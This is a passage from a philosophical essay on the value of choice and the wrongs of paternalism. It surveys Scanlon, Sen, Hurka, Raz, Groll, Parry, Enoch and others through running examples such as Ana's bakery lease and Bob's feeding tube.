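| Inform Everyone: a standard warning reaches the whole town | Hears it, stays in and is unharmed | Hears it, goes to look and suffers severe, permanent illness |
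| Vivid Warning: a more persuasive warning reaches fewer people | Never hears it and suffers severe, permanent illness | Hears it, stays in and is unharmed |
| Low Emissions: a cover makes the dust less harmful, but the warning reaches fewer people | Never hears it and coughs for a week | Hears it, stays in and is unharmed |

Under both Inform Everyone and Vivid Warning, one person becomes ill, and the illness is equally bad. Voorhoeve thinks most people would prefer Inform Everyone, because the woman could then have avoided her illness, while under Vivid Warning the man could not have been expected to avoid his. But he argues that Scanlon can't explain this preference, because Scanlon accepts that the only value of choice in this case is protection, and the standard warning did not protect the woman. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon says that she would have been better off without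 the warning.

Scanlon responds that people in general have reason to want the warning. He thinks we may rely on such general reasons partly because keeping track of everyone's particular needs and weaknesses would be too burdensome. Voorhoeve replies that the officials don't need to keep track of anyone. They already know that somebody will react to the standard warning by going to look, and governments use the same kind of information when they put pictures instead of text on cigarette packets. This seems right to me about the waste case, and it makes normalized value harder to defend than it first seemed, because it is reasonable to assume ordinary self-control when nothing better is known, but the officials have better information.

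The Forfeiture View easily supports Inform Everyone, since the woman knowingly took the risk. But it also supports Inform Everyone over Low Emissions, because only the man with the cough would have a complaint. The officials would therefore have to let the woman fall permanently ill to spare him a week of coughing. Voorhoeve takes this as a reason to reject the view, because it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own bad choices.

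His alternative is based on what an informed and capable person could achieve and how likely she is to choose well. If someone could not reasonably have been expected to choose differently, only the outcome counts. Under Inform Everyone, the woman can stay healthy by staying in, and her worst option is no worse than what happens to the man under Vivid Warning, so her position is better than his. But she is strongly tempted to do something that will ruin her health, and Voorhoeve thinks this makes her position worse than having a cough for a week. He therefore prefers Low Emissions to Inform Everyone, and Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning.

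This matches most people's judgments, but it gives value to a safe option that the woman will predictably not take. An instrumentalist would say that this option does her no good. Voorhoeve could answer that the officials' prediction is about the town, and that anyone who turns out to be curious can still stay in. This answer is less comforting if, as he assumes, people do not choose their dispositions. *Harmful Choices* (2013) examines both philosophers' accounts and asks whether we should favour policies that give people choices even if they do not fully control how they choose.

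### Olsaretti's objection

Voorhoeve also thinks the man who forgot the warning is no problem for the Forfeiture View. If knowingly taking a risk is one way to lose the right to complain, carelessness could be another. Serena Olsaretti, in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), describes a stronger version, on which people may be made to bear certain burdens if *and only if* they actively chose them. The forgetful man is a counterexample to that version if Scanlon is right about him.

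Olsaretti's main objection is that Scanlon's account, in its most distinctive form, can justify holding people responsible for only a limited range of burdens. Scanlon could expand it to cover more, but she doubts that it would then still differ from a plausible version of the Forfeiture View.

In *Reply to Serena Olsaretti*, Scanlon (2013) examines how the value of choice is supposed to justify principles and institutions. His restatement from the same year deals with cases that seem to favour forfeiture. Nobody should end up married, or lose most of their property, because they forgot to reply to a letter. These changes seem to require a deliberate decision. Scanlon agrees, but he thinks this is because so much is at stake that nothing less would protect people well enough. Less is at stake with old shoes in a locker, and there is a limit to how much trouble the gym's owner has to take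 over them.

The two views still explain these cases differently. Scanlon thinks a deliberate decision matters when people have good reason to want that protection, while a defender of forfeiture thinks the decision has moral force of its own. But if both views require a deliberate decision in the same cases, Olsaretti is right that it becomes hard to tell them apart by their verdicts.

### Patients who want to be asked

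The warnings in the waste case are valuable only as protection. In medicine, people may want a choice even when it doesn't protect them. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, gives the example of two very similar antibiotics. A patient may think the doctor is better at choosing between them, and the choice will hardly affect the patient's life. The patient may still want to be asked, because being asked shows that the doctor sees them as a competent and equal member of society.

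Walker concludes that the opportunity to choose, rather than the act of choosing, has symbolic value, and that patients lose none of this value if they tell the doctor to decide. Scanlon's restaurant example suggests that this isn't always true. He keeps the menu because handing it over would reveal his ignorance. Walker's claim is more plausible in medicine, where knowing less than the doctor usually isn't embarrassing.

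But the opportunity has to be genuine, and it isn't if doctors act on a patient's decision only when they approve of it or of how the patient reached it. Walker is especially concerned about teenagers and older people whose abilities are declining, since both can struggle to be seen as competent. If other patients may go home when it would be safer to stay in hospital, these patients should be able to as well, even if they ignore the information the doctor gives them. Offering help with decisions can also be demeaning if only some patients are thought to need it.

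This does not mean doctors must do whatever patients ask. A doctor who refuses to provide a treatment that won't work implies nothing about the patient's competence, and the bad choices Walker wants doctors to respect are refusals of treatment.

Cases where a patient may really be unable to decide are harder. Walker accepts that it is not normally demeaning to treat people as unable to do something they can't do. Whether an older patient has been insulted then seems to depend partly on how competent they are, the question Walker hoped to move away from. But part of the argument still holds, because a hospital that makes only its older patients prove they understand their treatment treats them as inferior, even if the test is accurate.

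### Reasons a person did not need

The adviser and the teenager's mother both take a choice away. In *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy* (2026), Chipp-Miller and Davia argue that well-meaning people can also cause a loss by giving someone an extra reason to act. What an action expresses often depends on the reasons behind it, so a new reason can change what the action can express. They think people have a moral interest in keeping opportunities to express things through their actions, because controlling what their actions express is part of shaping a meaningful life.

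Suppose Ana has decided to lease the shop, knowing that she could lose her savings. Signing would show how much the bakery means to her. Before she signs, the adviser, who now wants to help, promises to cover any losses. Ana then signs, as she was going to do anyway. She gets the same shop with less risk, but signing no longer shows that she was willing to risk her savings for it. Chipp-Miller and Davia conclude that it is sometimes wrong to give people new reasons to do what they were already going to do.

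Ana could turn the promise down, which might show her commitment even more clearly. But she would give up real security to do so, and refusing a friend's help could suggest something she doesn't mean. She might also be delighted to have the guarantee. The example makes it plausible that the adviser's help has a downside for her, but whether the adviser wrongs her depends on how much the risk meant to her and how much she needed the help.

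### If nobody expects people to choose

Scanlon defines symbolic value in terms of what people normally expect each other to decide, and in 2019 he noted that it depends on social conventions. So it could disappear if those conventions changed. Suppose Ana lives in a country where an office has assigned everyone's job for generations. Nobody there, including Ana, thinks less of her for not having chosen her job. She may still want her work to reflect her own judgment, and she may be able to choose better than the office, but she has no symbolic reason to want the choice.

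Symbolic value therefore explains why it is wrong to take a choice away from one person or group much better than it explains why it is wrong to take it away from everyone. The same is true of the fourth condition on paternalist laws, which a law can meet if it is based on the assumption that everybody chooses badly. Philosophers who think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting face a similar question.

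But whether Ana has a symbolic complaint depends on whom we compare her with. In his restatement, Scanlon writes about the choices that "people like me" are expected to make. If fathers choose husbands for all the women in a country, no woman there falls below what people expect of women, but the expectation treats women as less competent than men. If we compared these women only with each other, choice would lose its symbolic value where the inequality was most complete. Walker avoids this problem by asking whether patients have the same standing as other people, including their doctors. By that standard, Ana would still have a symbolic complaint if the officials who ran the job office could choose their own work.

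Suppose they can't, and the office assigns their jobs by the same rules. People who had grown up expecting to choose their work would have felt insulted when the office first opened, but their grandchildren would not. If the grandchildren are still missing something even when the office assigns jobs well, it can't be symbolic value.

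## The view that choosing is good in itself

A defender of the intrinsic view would say that the grandchildren lack the choice itself. Their jobs may suit them, and nobody thinks less of them, but none of them chose their work. On this view, that makes their lives worse in one respect, even if they never notice.

In *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1987) criticised his fellow economists for relying on the best-member rule, which he thought made sense only for someone who sees no intrinsic importance in having choices. The disagreement doesn't simply divide left from right. By Sen's account, Karl Marx and the free-market economist James Buchanan both valued freedom for itself, while Milton Friedman defended it mainly because it is productive.

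In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) rejects the intrinsic view but explains what it implies. If freedom of choice has intrinsic value, then picking an option from several should be better, other effects aside, than getting the same option with no alternative. Suppose Ana would have taken the insurance job anyway. On this view, the adviser's call still made her worse off, although she works in the same office for the same pay.

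It is harder to say how much worse off Ana is. Suppose the adviser could get her a third job that every sensible person would rank just above both the insurance office and the bakery, but only by closing off those two. The philosopher Giuliano Pontara used a case like this against the intrinsic view. If Ana is better off with the third job, the value of choosing can't make up for even a tiny difference in the result. Gustafsson opposes the view but doesn't find this case decisive. He thinks someone could reasonably insist that choosing between the two slightly worse jobs would be better for her. But anyone who insists on this should be able to explain what is so good about choosing.

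### How a result comes about

One answer is that we can't fully describe what happened to a person without saying what else she could have done. In Sen's example, which Gustafsson recounts, two people are starving. One has no food, while the other could eat but refuses to for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is in a better situation overall.

Similarly, Ana might choose the insurance job over a bakery, or she might take it because the adviser left her no other option. If she leases the shop and it fails, she took the risk herself, which is better than failing in a shop that somebody else pushed her into. But it doesn't follow that failing in a shop she chose is better than doing well in an office. The people in Sen's example end up with the same thing, so we can't use it to work out how much worse a result Ana should accept in order to choose.

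An instrumentalist could reply that fasting and starving are different results, and that fasting is the better one. Sen himself noticed this possibility. Gustafsson points out that choice still has a role here, since the second person is fasting rather than starving because he could have eaten. An instrumentalist who describes results in this way therefore accepts that unused alternatives matter.

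A more serious difficulty is that fasting expresses devotion, so Scanlon's representative value may explain the whole example. Someone who goes hungry all day because he is absorbed in a computer game could also have eaten, but it is much less clear that this makes his hunger better than anyone else's. The fasting example therefore shows that choosing is part of what makes *some* outcomes good, but a defender of the intrinsic view needs it to be good more generally.

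Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside she would believe they were real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. But the machine is an odd test of the value of choice, since its user has chosen nearly everything that seems to happen to her and still isn't living much of a life.

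Nozick's "result machine" is closer to Ana's situation. It produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of someone who uses it to produce a cure for the common cold and then has the experience of discovering the cure through her own research. The cure is real, so if she has missed anything, it must be the work of finding it. Nozick was most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us".

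Suppose a result machine could run Ana's bakery, with real loaves, customers and money. She might still want to run it herself, even if the machine baked better bread. Nozick later wrote that we would give up some happiness for other things we value. He didn't say how much, so we can't tell from his argument whether deciding for herself is worth the 9 points she loses by it in the earlier calculation.

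The main objection is that doing something isn't the same as choosing it. A conscript ordered to bake bread really does bake it. Ana will also do real work at the insurance office, and the adviser hasn't put her in a tank. Nozick would probably reply that deciding what to do is one of the things people want to do for themselves. In 1989, he wrote that we want our choosing to be real and free, and not just to seem so. This states the intrinsic view directly. The machines give strong reason to think that people want to act, but weaker reason to think that they want to have chosen the action.

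### What more options add

In a 1987 article that Gustafsson discusses, Thomas Hurka explains why choosing itself might be good. He describes agency as an ideal of making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. People realise this ideal more fully when they have more options. Someone who has only the best of ten options can say yes to it, while someone who has all ten can also say "no nine times" and is responsible for each refusal.

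If Ana takes the insurance job while the lease is still open, she makes it true that she works in insurance and also that she doesn't run a bakery. After the adviser's call, it is the adviser who has made the second fact true. On Hurka's account, Ana's choice has the value of agency even if it is a bad one, because if she leases the shop and it fails, she has determined just as many facts about her life as if it had succeeded.

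The obvious worry is that refusals are too easy to multiply. If the landlord offered Ana the shop with a door in any of fifty colours, she could say no forty-nine more times. Hurka discusses the objection that trivial options don't provide valuable agency because they have nothing to do with goals that structure days or years of a person's life. If agency matters more when such goals are at stake, the extra door colours add very little value, and choosing a career is worth more than choosing a dinner. This answer doesn't cover important options that no sensible person would take. Gustafsson, for example, doubts that a worker gains anything of value from being free to accept a lower salary.

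Hurka's view faces another problem. The adviser's call also affects the world, so the adviser gains roughly the agency that Ana loses. If agency is equally good whoever has it, the call only moves it from one person to another. A defender of Hurka has to say that determining the facts of *her own* life is good for Ana in a way that determining them isn't good for the adviser. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the idea that making a difference is good.

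Ian Carter, in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), starts from a different question. We often say that one country is freer than another, or that a law makes people less free, but why should we care how much freedom people have? Carter's answer, which he developed in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), is that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that it is valuable simply as freedom. This is in addition to the specific value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross a street (Garnett's examples).

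Non-specific value is easy to confuse with intrinsic value. Money has non-specific value, since a hundred pounds is worth having before its owner knows what to buy, but it is valuable only as a means. Freedom could be valuable in the same way. Ana doesn't know at thirty what she will want at fifty, so she has reason to keep many possibilities open even though she can't say which she will need. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued that because nobody knows in advance what will lead to progress, it is useful for a society to leave people free to try many things.

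An instrumentalist can accept all of this. The argument from ignorance also fails if somebody knows what Ana will want, as Bhattacharya's omniscient planner does. The intrinsic view holds only if freedom as such is good for its own sake or has constitutive value, for example as a part of agency. In either case, the adviser's call takes some freedom from Ana, and the loss is the same whether the bakery would have thrived or gone bankrupt.

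Critics doubt that the total amount of freedom matters. Charles Taylor compared restrictions on worship with restrictions on traffic. A government that bans religion but has few traffic lights may block fewer everyday actions than a tolerant government that has many. Most people would still much rather live in the tolerant country. Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who writes on paternalism) and Will Kymlicka conclude that only particular freedoms matter, and that talk of overall freedom adds nothing.

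Carter partly agrees. If we measure freedom by the value of what it lets people do, he says, then "more freedom" is just another way of talking about those valuable things. But we could measure how much action is open to a person without judging its worth. He thinks the amount of freedom and the value of particular freedoms both matter, so he can say the tolerant country is better even if its people have less freedom overall. This is consistent, but it implies that being able to drive through a junction without stopping is worth something even to people who never go that way. Readers who find this hard to believe will probably side with Dworkin and Kymlicka.

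Robert Sugden agrees that freedom is valuable as such but argues that nobody can measure it, because any way of dividing up and counting actions depends on some view of what is important. Carter replies that we may need ethical reasons to pick a measure, but the measure itself can still leave out how valuable each action is.

### Worthwhile options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives choice a more limited role. He thinks that autonomy is part of a good life, at least in societies like ours, and that it requires an adequate range of options. In one of his examples, a man has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive but no way out. He can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. He makes plenty of choices, but they are too trivial to make him autonomous.

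As Gustafsson explains, Raz thinks choice is valuable where options offer different kinds of value, so that a reasonable person could choose either. Ana's options are like this, since the job offers security and the bakery offers independence and a craft. The adviser's success rate is an advantage only if one option is better for Ana, for instance because the bakery would lose all her money. If neither is better overall, the adviser has no better option to identify, and Ana loses nothing by ignoring the advice.

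Raz also holds that options add to the value of autonomy only if they are good enough, so an autonomous life is good only if the person spends it on worthwhile things. Running a bakery is worth attempting, so Ana can benefit from having chosen it even if it is the worse option and fails. If she chose to sell fake medicines instead, having chosen freely would not make her life better.

Choosing can add value of its own even if it is good only when the chosen activity is worthwhile. Salt, similarly, improves a soup, although nobody would want a bowl of salt. An instrumentalist might say that all the value comes from the activity, but would then have to show that a worthwhile career is just as good for someone who never chose it, which is the point in dispute.

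In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues, against Raz, that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects in order to have an adequate range of options. For example, a shopkeeper who prides herself on her honesty would find it hard to live as an honest person, rather than one who merely never cheats, if she had no way of cheating her customers. A follower of Raz could reply that people would have enough opportunities to do wrong even if no one protected those opportunities.

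Wall also thinks we should ask whether a set of options is the best one for a person's autonomy, not just whether it is adequate. If Ana needs only an adequate range, one closed shop may not reduce her autonomy at all, as long as she can still decide enough other important things. Wall's standard makes it easier to say that she has lost some. But he also argues that, compared with natural obstacles, interference by other people affects the value of our options less than most writers suppose. If he is right, the adviser's call may do little more damage to Ana's options than the burst pipe did. Anyone who thinks the call is much worse needs a reason other than its effect on her options.

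### Promoting choice and respecting it

Suppose the adviser now agrees that choice is good in itself, but also knows that the bakery will probably bankrupt Ana and leave her paying off debts for ten years, with very few choices about where to live or what to do. An adviser who wants her to have as much freedom as possible over her whole life should still ring the landlord.

This follows from treating choice as a good to promote, and it applies to Carter's overall freedom and Hurka's agency as much as to happiness. Gerald Dworkin replied to Conly that people can honour a value without trying to produce as much of it as possible. Ralf Bader links these two attitudes to two explanations of why freedom matters. If freedom matters because it is good to have, we have reason to promote it, but if it matters because people have a standing that others must not violate, we have reason to respect it,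 mainly by not interfering.

Sen's position is in between. He objects to treating freedom only as a rule against interfering, because if it is bad for one person to coerce another, a third person may have reason to step in. He would include violations of freedom among an action's bad consequences, and he allows that deliberate violations may be especially bad. So he could count the call itself as a violation and weigh it against the ten years of freedom it saves, but a large enough gain in freedom could still outweigh it. Someone who thinks the adviser must leave the lease alone even when the gain is that large needs a reason that doesn't depend on how much choice Ana ends up with.

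### Choices that are bad to have

If choosing can be good in itself, it can presumably also be bad in itself. Bhattacharya lists several ways choosing can leave people worse off. It takes time and effort, makes people face unpleasant trade-offs, puts them under pressure by making them responsible for the result, and leads to regret. It may also raise their expectations, so that they are disappointed with a school they would have been content with if assigned to it. None of this makes choosing intrinsically bad in the stricter sense, though, since a pill that prevented the stress and regret would also remove what is bad about the choice.

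A pill might stop Sophie from feeling guilty about her choice, but she would still have picked which child would die, and this seems bad in itself. Hurka acknowledges that some gains in autonomy are not worth seeking. Sen notes that an extra option can be a burden, for example when morality would require a person to take it at great personal sacrifice. If Ana learned that only she could donate a kidney to a dying cousin, she would have one more option, and she might reasonably wish that she didn't.

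Something similar may be true of ordinary bad decisions. If Ana turns down the insurance job and the bakery fails, she is responsible for refusing the better option as well as for taking the worse one. On Hurka's account, that refusal is as much an exercise of agency as any other. Someone who doubts that the refusal makes her life better could say that agency is good only when people use it reasonably well, as Raz says that autonomy is good only when people use it for worthwhile things. But then part of the value of choosing depends on choosing well, which the adviser does better than Ana.

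## The view that a person's choices have authority over others

On the authority view, the adviser must not interfere with the lease, even if Ana is about to choose badly. Other people must accept her decision because it was hers to make, so the adviser shouldn't treat her choosing as one good in her life to weigh against her income and peace of mind.

Feinberg's comparison with an independent state leaves room for bad decisions. If a government introduces a foolish tax, a wiser government next door still has no right to repeal it. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he wrote that a life someone endangers by his own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg thought this was enough to give that person the final decision about his life, whether he decides well or badly, as long as the decision doesn't directly affect other people's interests. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the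 Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Feinberg held that giving people a benefit they would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for the criminal law to forbid anything. He thought such benefits don't count as reasons at all, not just that liberty usually outweighs them.

Stephen Darwall's distinction between care and respect, which he develops in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), helps explain how a loving adviser can go wrong. Someone who cares about Ana wants things to go well for her, and pays attention to her wishes because satisfying them usually helps. Respecting her means recognising her authority to make demands, including the demand that others leave her career to her. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, gives examples that show the difference. Fatima loves very loud concerts and won't wear earplugs. If she is ten, her father does nothing wrong by keeping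 her at home to protect her hearing. If she is an adult whose doctors have warned her that she may go deaf within a year, her friend Rob wrongs her by hiding her car keys. Rob may care about her as much as a father would and be just as right about the danger to her hearing, but the adult Fatima has an authority that the child lacks.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Several philosophers use Joseph Raz's concept of an exclusionary reason to explain how a choice can settle a matter without simply outweighing all the opposing reasons. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, whereas ordinary reasons count for or against doing something.

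van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, illustrates the idea with Raz's example of a banker who has to decide about an important investment at the end of an exhausting day. The likely return counts in favour of investing, and the risk counts against it. If she were fresh, she would weigh these and act on the result. Her tiredness doesn't belong on either side, because it makes the investment neither better nor worse. It is a reason not to act on her own weighing tonight. She can therefore sensibly leave the deal alone even though it looks good to her. Raising the return from 8 to 12 percent wouldn't change this, since her judgment of such figures is exactly what she has reason not to rely on.

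Exclusionary reasons also have a scope. In another of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the son's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience but not considerations of justice to other people.

In the earlier calculation, the adviser's decision was worth 9 more to Ana than her own decision was. If her authority were an ordinary reason, the adviser would have to ask whether it outweighs that difference, and might ring the landlord if the difference rose to 30. If it is an exclusionary reason, the adviser may not act on the difference, whatever its size. Reasons outside its scope still count, so the adviser can ring the landlord if the ovens would be a fire risk to the family upstairs.

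### Bob's feeding tube

A helper can apparently do exactly what someone wants, because they want it, and still fail to respect them. Groll argues this in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), which begins with Bob, a stroke patient whose doctor tells him he needs a feeding tube through his abdominal wall.

Suppose Bob refuses the feeding tube. The doctor thinks that it would keep him well nourished, but that forcing it on him would distress him and that people's lives tend to go better when their own wishes shape them. Weighing these effects, the doctor concludes that Bob will be slightly better off without the tube and leaves him alone. Bob's refusal made the difference, but if the tube had been a little more beneficial, the doctor would have inserted it anyway.

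As Begon explains, Groll would say that the doctor treated Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that it was the weightiest consideration in a judgment about his good. This is the right way to treat the will of a patient who can't make the decision. But a competent patient's will should be "structurally decisive", meaning that it removes the other considerations about his good from the deliberation. The adviser could make the doctor's mistake without touching the telephone, by leaving the lease alone only because Ana would lose more than 9 points through resentment. The adviser would still be treating the decision as the adviser's to make.

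David Enoch reached a similar view in 2016 by asking whether we can wrong somebody by believing, on good evidence, that they will probably decide badly. It is hard to see how we could, because whether they will decide badly is a question of fact. Ana can't reasonably demand that the adviser forget how the last ten decisions turned out. Enoch therefore argues that the wrong lies in acting on the belief. On his view, Ana's autonomy gives the adviser an exclusionary reason not to let the prediction affect how he or she treats Ana's options.

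### Distrust as an insult

Other philosophers think the helper's distrust is itself the problem. On Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes in his later paper, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment or agency for another person's because she regards hers as superior in some respect. She does this in matters that concern that person's interests or are legitimately under that person's control.

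This covers much more than coercion. Begon recounts Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend put up shelves because the friend ought to learn carpentry and won't learn without a push. It even covers cases where nobody is trying to benefit the person. At a conference, a participant interrupts a questioner and finishes the question for her, believing he can phrase it better. Shiffrin thinks he insults her in the same way. Few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of this case.

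Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), keeps the requirement that the paternalist is trying to benefit the other person. He adds that a negative judgment about her ability to pursue her own good must motivate the act. The paternalist treats an adult as though she lacked, at least for the moment, the capacity to form and carry out a plan of life, and so gives her an inferior status. This resembles Scanlon's symbolic value, except that the insult comes from the paternalist's motive and doesn't depend on what people in her society normally decide for themselves.

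George Tsai thinks that even arguing with someone can be paternalistic. Suppose the adviser expects Ana to choose badly, and so arrives on Monday morning, before she has begun to think, with a folder of reports on bakeries that went bankrupt. Ana keeps both options and hears nothing false, but the adviser has pre-empted her deliberation out of the same distrust that might have led to the telephone call. So an adviser who only argues for the job may still be acting paternalistically, and it matters whether Ana had a chance to think first.

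Peter de Marneffe objects that distrust is neither unique to paternalism nor always insulting. Governments also substitute their judgment for a driver's when they set a speed limit. And someone can think that a person reasons imperfectly while thinking that everyone does. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) similarly argues, against Quong, that a state doesn't deny or lower a citizen's moral status by acting on a *justified* negative judgment about her reasoning or willpower. Contempt among policymakers would still be a reason for concern.

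These objections work well against an account based only on insult. Ana's adviser has good evidence and may feel no contempt for her. The adviser may even remember being very bad at such decisions at Ana's age. If the call still wrongs Ana, something other than insult must make it wrong.

The idea of substituting one's judgment for another's may also depend on the authority it is supposed to explain. Groll compares it with substitution in ice hockey, where the word only describes which player was on the ice first. But a paternalist can substitute her judgment for somebody's before that person has formed one, so here the word can't refer to the order of events. If Ana's view prevails over the adviser's, nobody accuses her of substituting her judgment for the adviser's. We say this only of the adviser because we already think the decision belongs to Ana. Shiffrin herself says that a full account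 of paternalism needs an account of what people have a right to control.

### The use of another person's good

The adviser could deny that the call infringed any such right, since Ana had no claim to the shop. Groll answers a version of this defence by changing the story about Fatima so that she can reach the concert only in Rob's car. Rob hides his keys because he knows she would take the car without asking. He has every right to keep his car, yet many people would still call his action paternalistic.

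Groll thinks that Rob violates a different right: a competent adult's right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. This shifts attention from Fatima's action, which affects Rob as well as her, to Rob's reason for acting. In Ana's case, the landlord could let the shop to someone who offers more rent without wronging her. But if the landlord turned her away only to protect her from her own choice, she would have a complaint, even though the shop and the rent were the same.

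An obvious objection is that this right would make it wrong to organise a surprise party. Groll replies that people who give presents or donate to charity normally assume that the recipients would welcome it, and would hesitate if they learned otherwise. Couples give each other broad permission to look after one another, and students who join a class let the professor require drafts for their benefit. An old family friend can presumably bring Ana soup when she is ill, but it would take much more than friendship to authorise the call to the landlord.

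In *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)*, Jonathan Parry (2026) develops the idea into a theory of what people control. The theory starts from the fact that competent people have normative powers, which are powers to change what others are permitted to do. For example, a friend who takes Ana's bicycle isn't stealing it if she told him to take it, and a dentist who pulls her tooth isn't assaulting her if she agreed to it. She can also say no in both cases, and her refusal makes the action wrong even if it would do her good.

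Parry proposes that each person has a similar right to control how others use her *good*. To use Ana's good is to justify an action by the benefit it brings her. In a 2024 talk with the same title, Parry explained that when someone rejects a benefit, other people may not use it to justify their actions. Once Ana has turned down this kind of help, the adviser may no longer justify an action by saying it was better for her, even if the adviser is right that she would earn more in insurance. Similarly, someone can't justify taking her bicycle by saying they needed to get to the station.

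This explains why successful interference can still be wrong. Suppose a neighbour lets himself into Ana's kitchen while she is away and does the washing-up. She has lost nothing, but she can object because it is her kitchen. In Parry's view, people who benefit us against our will also trespass on something that is ours to control. The neighbour can trespass without having a low opinion of Ana, so this view avoids de Marneffe's objection. The trespass may still be disrespectful, because he treats her as lacking a right that she has.

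Ana had not yet decided when the call came, so she never rejected anything. The adviser still wrongs her if the wrong is, as LSE's summary of the 2026 article describes it, trying to benefit people "without adequately consulting" their will. That description covers more than benefits people have refused. It also applies to a doctor in one of Groll's examples from 2012, who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and therefore operates before the patient wakes up. The patient would have agreed, so neither the outcome nor the patient's preference gives any ground for complaint, but the doctor made sure that the patient had no say.

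The weakest point in the theory is the comparison with property. If a friend takes Ana's bicycle, Ana can't ride it, but she can still pursue her own good no matter how often the adviser mentions it. van Oosterum, who discusses Parry's earlier work and an unpublished manuscript, grants that some reasons are *about* Ana but finds it mysterious how they could *belong* to her. He adds that even if it would be valuable for people to have this power, it doesn't follow that they have it. Parry could answer that the same is true of familiar powers. It is hard to say what the power to make a promise consists of, except that people have good reason to want to be able to bind themselves. If that is enough for promises, the value of controlling one's own good might be enough here. But people rely on promises all the time, whereas many would deny that they can veto someone else's reasons.

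### Sovereignty and non-alienation

An adviser who knew Ana extremely well could also defend the call by saying that it gave her the life she really wanted. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, helps show what is right and wrong with this defence by distinguishing two values that people call autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say about how things go. *Non-alienation* is living by one's own deep commitments.

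Enoch imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet, because he wants to stay healthy and be there for the people he loves, but gives in to a fancy dessert. Nobody forced him, so he has sovereignty, meaning the final say over what he eats, but he acts against his own commitments. If his son takes the dessert away despite his protests, what Enoch eats fits his commitments better, but he loses the final say. The son has promoted one kind of autonomy, living by one's commitments, but reduced the other, sovereignty.

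Now suppose that what Ana cares about most is being able to support her elderly mother, and that the bakery is a passing enthusiasm. The adviser's call may then bring her life closer to her deepest values. It still takes the decision out of her hands. In this paper, Enoch mostly treats both kinds of autonomy as parts of a good life, and if they are only that, a large enough gain in non-alienation might make up for some loss of sovereignty. Feinberg's sovereignty is a right against other people, so the adviser can't compensate for infringing it by making Ana's life more her own in another respect. (Enoch has also used the distinction to work out when hypothetical consent matters.)

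A person can lose some autonomy even when she keeps the final say and acts on her commitments. Enoch's example is a cafeteria customer who keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon. The owner puts the bacon below eye level, where people are less likely to choose it. The customer can still easily reach down and take it, and he keeps to his commitments by leaving it. But a good explanation of why he didn't take the bacon has to mention the owner.

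Enoch thinks full autonomy requires people to live by their commitments *because* they had the final say. Similarly, an archer who shoots skilfully and hits the target hasn't fully achieved something if the arrow hit by a fluke. The adviser could break this connection without ringing anyone. Suppose Ana agrees to almost anything after a good meal, so the adviser brings up the insurance job over coffee on Thursday night. She accepts it herself, and it suits her values, but she accepts partly because of the adviser's timing. On his view, that is a flaw in how she came to decide. Enoch leaves open whether a particular nudge is wrong, and an adviser who has to raise the subject at some point may not have wronged her.

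### Tom and the rabbit

Many people who resent interference also support some of it. Begon mentions laws that ban slavery contracts, ban the sale of heroin, or make people wear seat belts. Even Mill and Feinberg would not let people sell themselves into slavery. Most critics of paternalism therefore say it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is always a reason against it, though other considerations may justify it.

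van Oosterum argues that anyone who relies on exclusionary reasons has no right to this moderate position. He adapts a case from Arneson about Tom, a competent young man who wants to end his life over a disappointment. Perhaps somebody else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home from the shelter. Tom knows that he will probably change his mind, and his friends have tried to talk him out of it. Van Oosterum thinks they may stop him, and most people will agree.

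But the natural justification for stopping Tom is that he may have a good life ahead of him. If Tom's authority excludes all reasons based on his own good, his friends may not act on this one, however strong it is. If a strong enough reason of this kind can defeat his authority, then his authority seems to be just a heavy consideration to weigh against others. Raz himself said that exclusionary reasons would no longer be distinctive if they had to be weighed against the reasons they exclude.

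A defender might say that Tom's friends wrong him but act rightly, just as I would wrong a friend but act rightly if I broke a promise to meet her because I stopped to help someone hit by a car. Van Oosterum replies that the injured stranger's need justifies breaking the promise. In Tom's case, only his own good could justify what his friends do, and on Van Oosterum's reading of Parry's earlier view, Tom's good can no longer justify anything once he has refused.

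Parry suggested a different reading to van Oosterum, on which using Tom's good against his will wrongs Tom but doesn't stop that good from counting. Van Oosterum doubts that the view would then differ much from other forms of antipaternalism. This may be a fair criticism of the view's originality, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Groll's version already takes this form, since it holds that hard paternalism always violates a right but that the right need not be absolute.

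Another response is to limit the exclusion, so that Tom's authority rules out reasons based on ordinary benefits but not the reason to save his life. Van Oosterum looks for a principled place to draw this line and doesn't find one. If well-being consists of a list of goods, it is unclear which ones authority should exclude. If it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, any threshold seems arbitrary, and the person who will feel the pain no longer gets to decide how much is too much. If it consists of getting what one wants, we could allow interference only with uninformed desires, but Tom is well informed.

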